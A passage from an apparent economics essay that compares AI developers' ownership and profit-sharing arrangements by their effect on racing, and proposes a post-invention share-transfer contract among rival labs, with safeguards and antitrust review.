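Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The company still keeps everything it earns, so neither its prize nor its rivals' payoffs change. The pledges needn't change the founders' incentives either, because the founders give away the same 80% of their shares whether the company wins or loses. They can also give the shares away without losing control of most shareholder votes, so the pledges don't require them to share power over the company.

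| Arrangement | Effect on racing |
|---|---|
| Illustrative windfall clause | Only shrinks the prize, by less than half |
| OpenAI's former profit cap | Only shrank the prize, above 100 times the first investors' money |
| OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake | Neither shrinks the prize nor pays rivals |
| Foundation's right to extra shares | Only shrinks the prize, slightly and after 15 years |
| OpenAI's offer of 1–5% to the public | Neither, if the public holds ordinary shares |
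| Sanders's bill | Neither, if the public holds ordinary shares without votes |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | Neither |

### A commitment aimed at racing

A commitment meant to curb racing would make the winner pay the other leading developers. Developers could pay in cash or exchange shares, but the timing of a share exchange matters a great deal.

Suppose the investors in each of the three firms swap shares at the start, so that they keep 62.5% of their own firm and get 18.75% of each rival. This divides the prize the same way as the earlier split that produced the efficient pace. But it also divides the research costs, so a firm that speeds up passes some of its added costs to its rivals, and the pace falls only to about 0.128. To reach the efficient pace of 0.10, the investors would have to keep 40% of their own firm and hold 30% of each rival, which is close to a merger.

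The firms can avoid this by promising shares that the winner issues only after the invention exists. By then each firm has paid for its own research, so the shares divide the prize but not the costs. Giving each rival 18.75% of the winner is then enough. But rivals must trust the winner to hand the shares over, whereas with a swap at the start they would already own them. Developers who expect the winner to become very powerful might prefer to exchange some shares early, even though this slows the race less.

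A contract along these lines would need at least the following terms:

- Independent tests decide which developers qualify as serious competitors and when one of them has won. A firm that does little research can't collect money just by joining.
- The duties begin only when every developer on the list has signed, and they continue to bind a firm that later pulls ahead.
- An outside valuer works out what the winner owes, so that rivals don't have to show each other their prices or costs.
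- The shares carry no votes, and the recipients must sell them within a fixed period.
- Nobody can change the terms without the consent of all the signatories and an independent trustee.

The limit on how long rivals can keep the shares is meant to protect customers. A company that owns nearly a fifth of a competitor loses part of the gain from undercutting it. If rivals had to transfer the shares to outside investors within a year or two, the payment would still narrow the prize gap, but the companies would soon regain their full incentive to compete on price.

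Competition authorities would have to examine the agreement before it took effect. They could check that it didn't limit prices, output or independent research, and could require a share of the gains for the public. Without their approval, every signatory would risk lawsuits, and the winner would have an excuse not to pay.

No leading developer has publicly made a commitment of this kind. Google owns a stake in Anthropic, but Anthropic doesn't own a matching share of Google's AI business. OpenAI promised in its charter to help a rival that was close to success, but didn't require that rival to share its profits.
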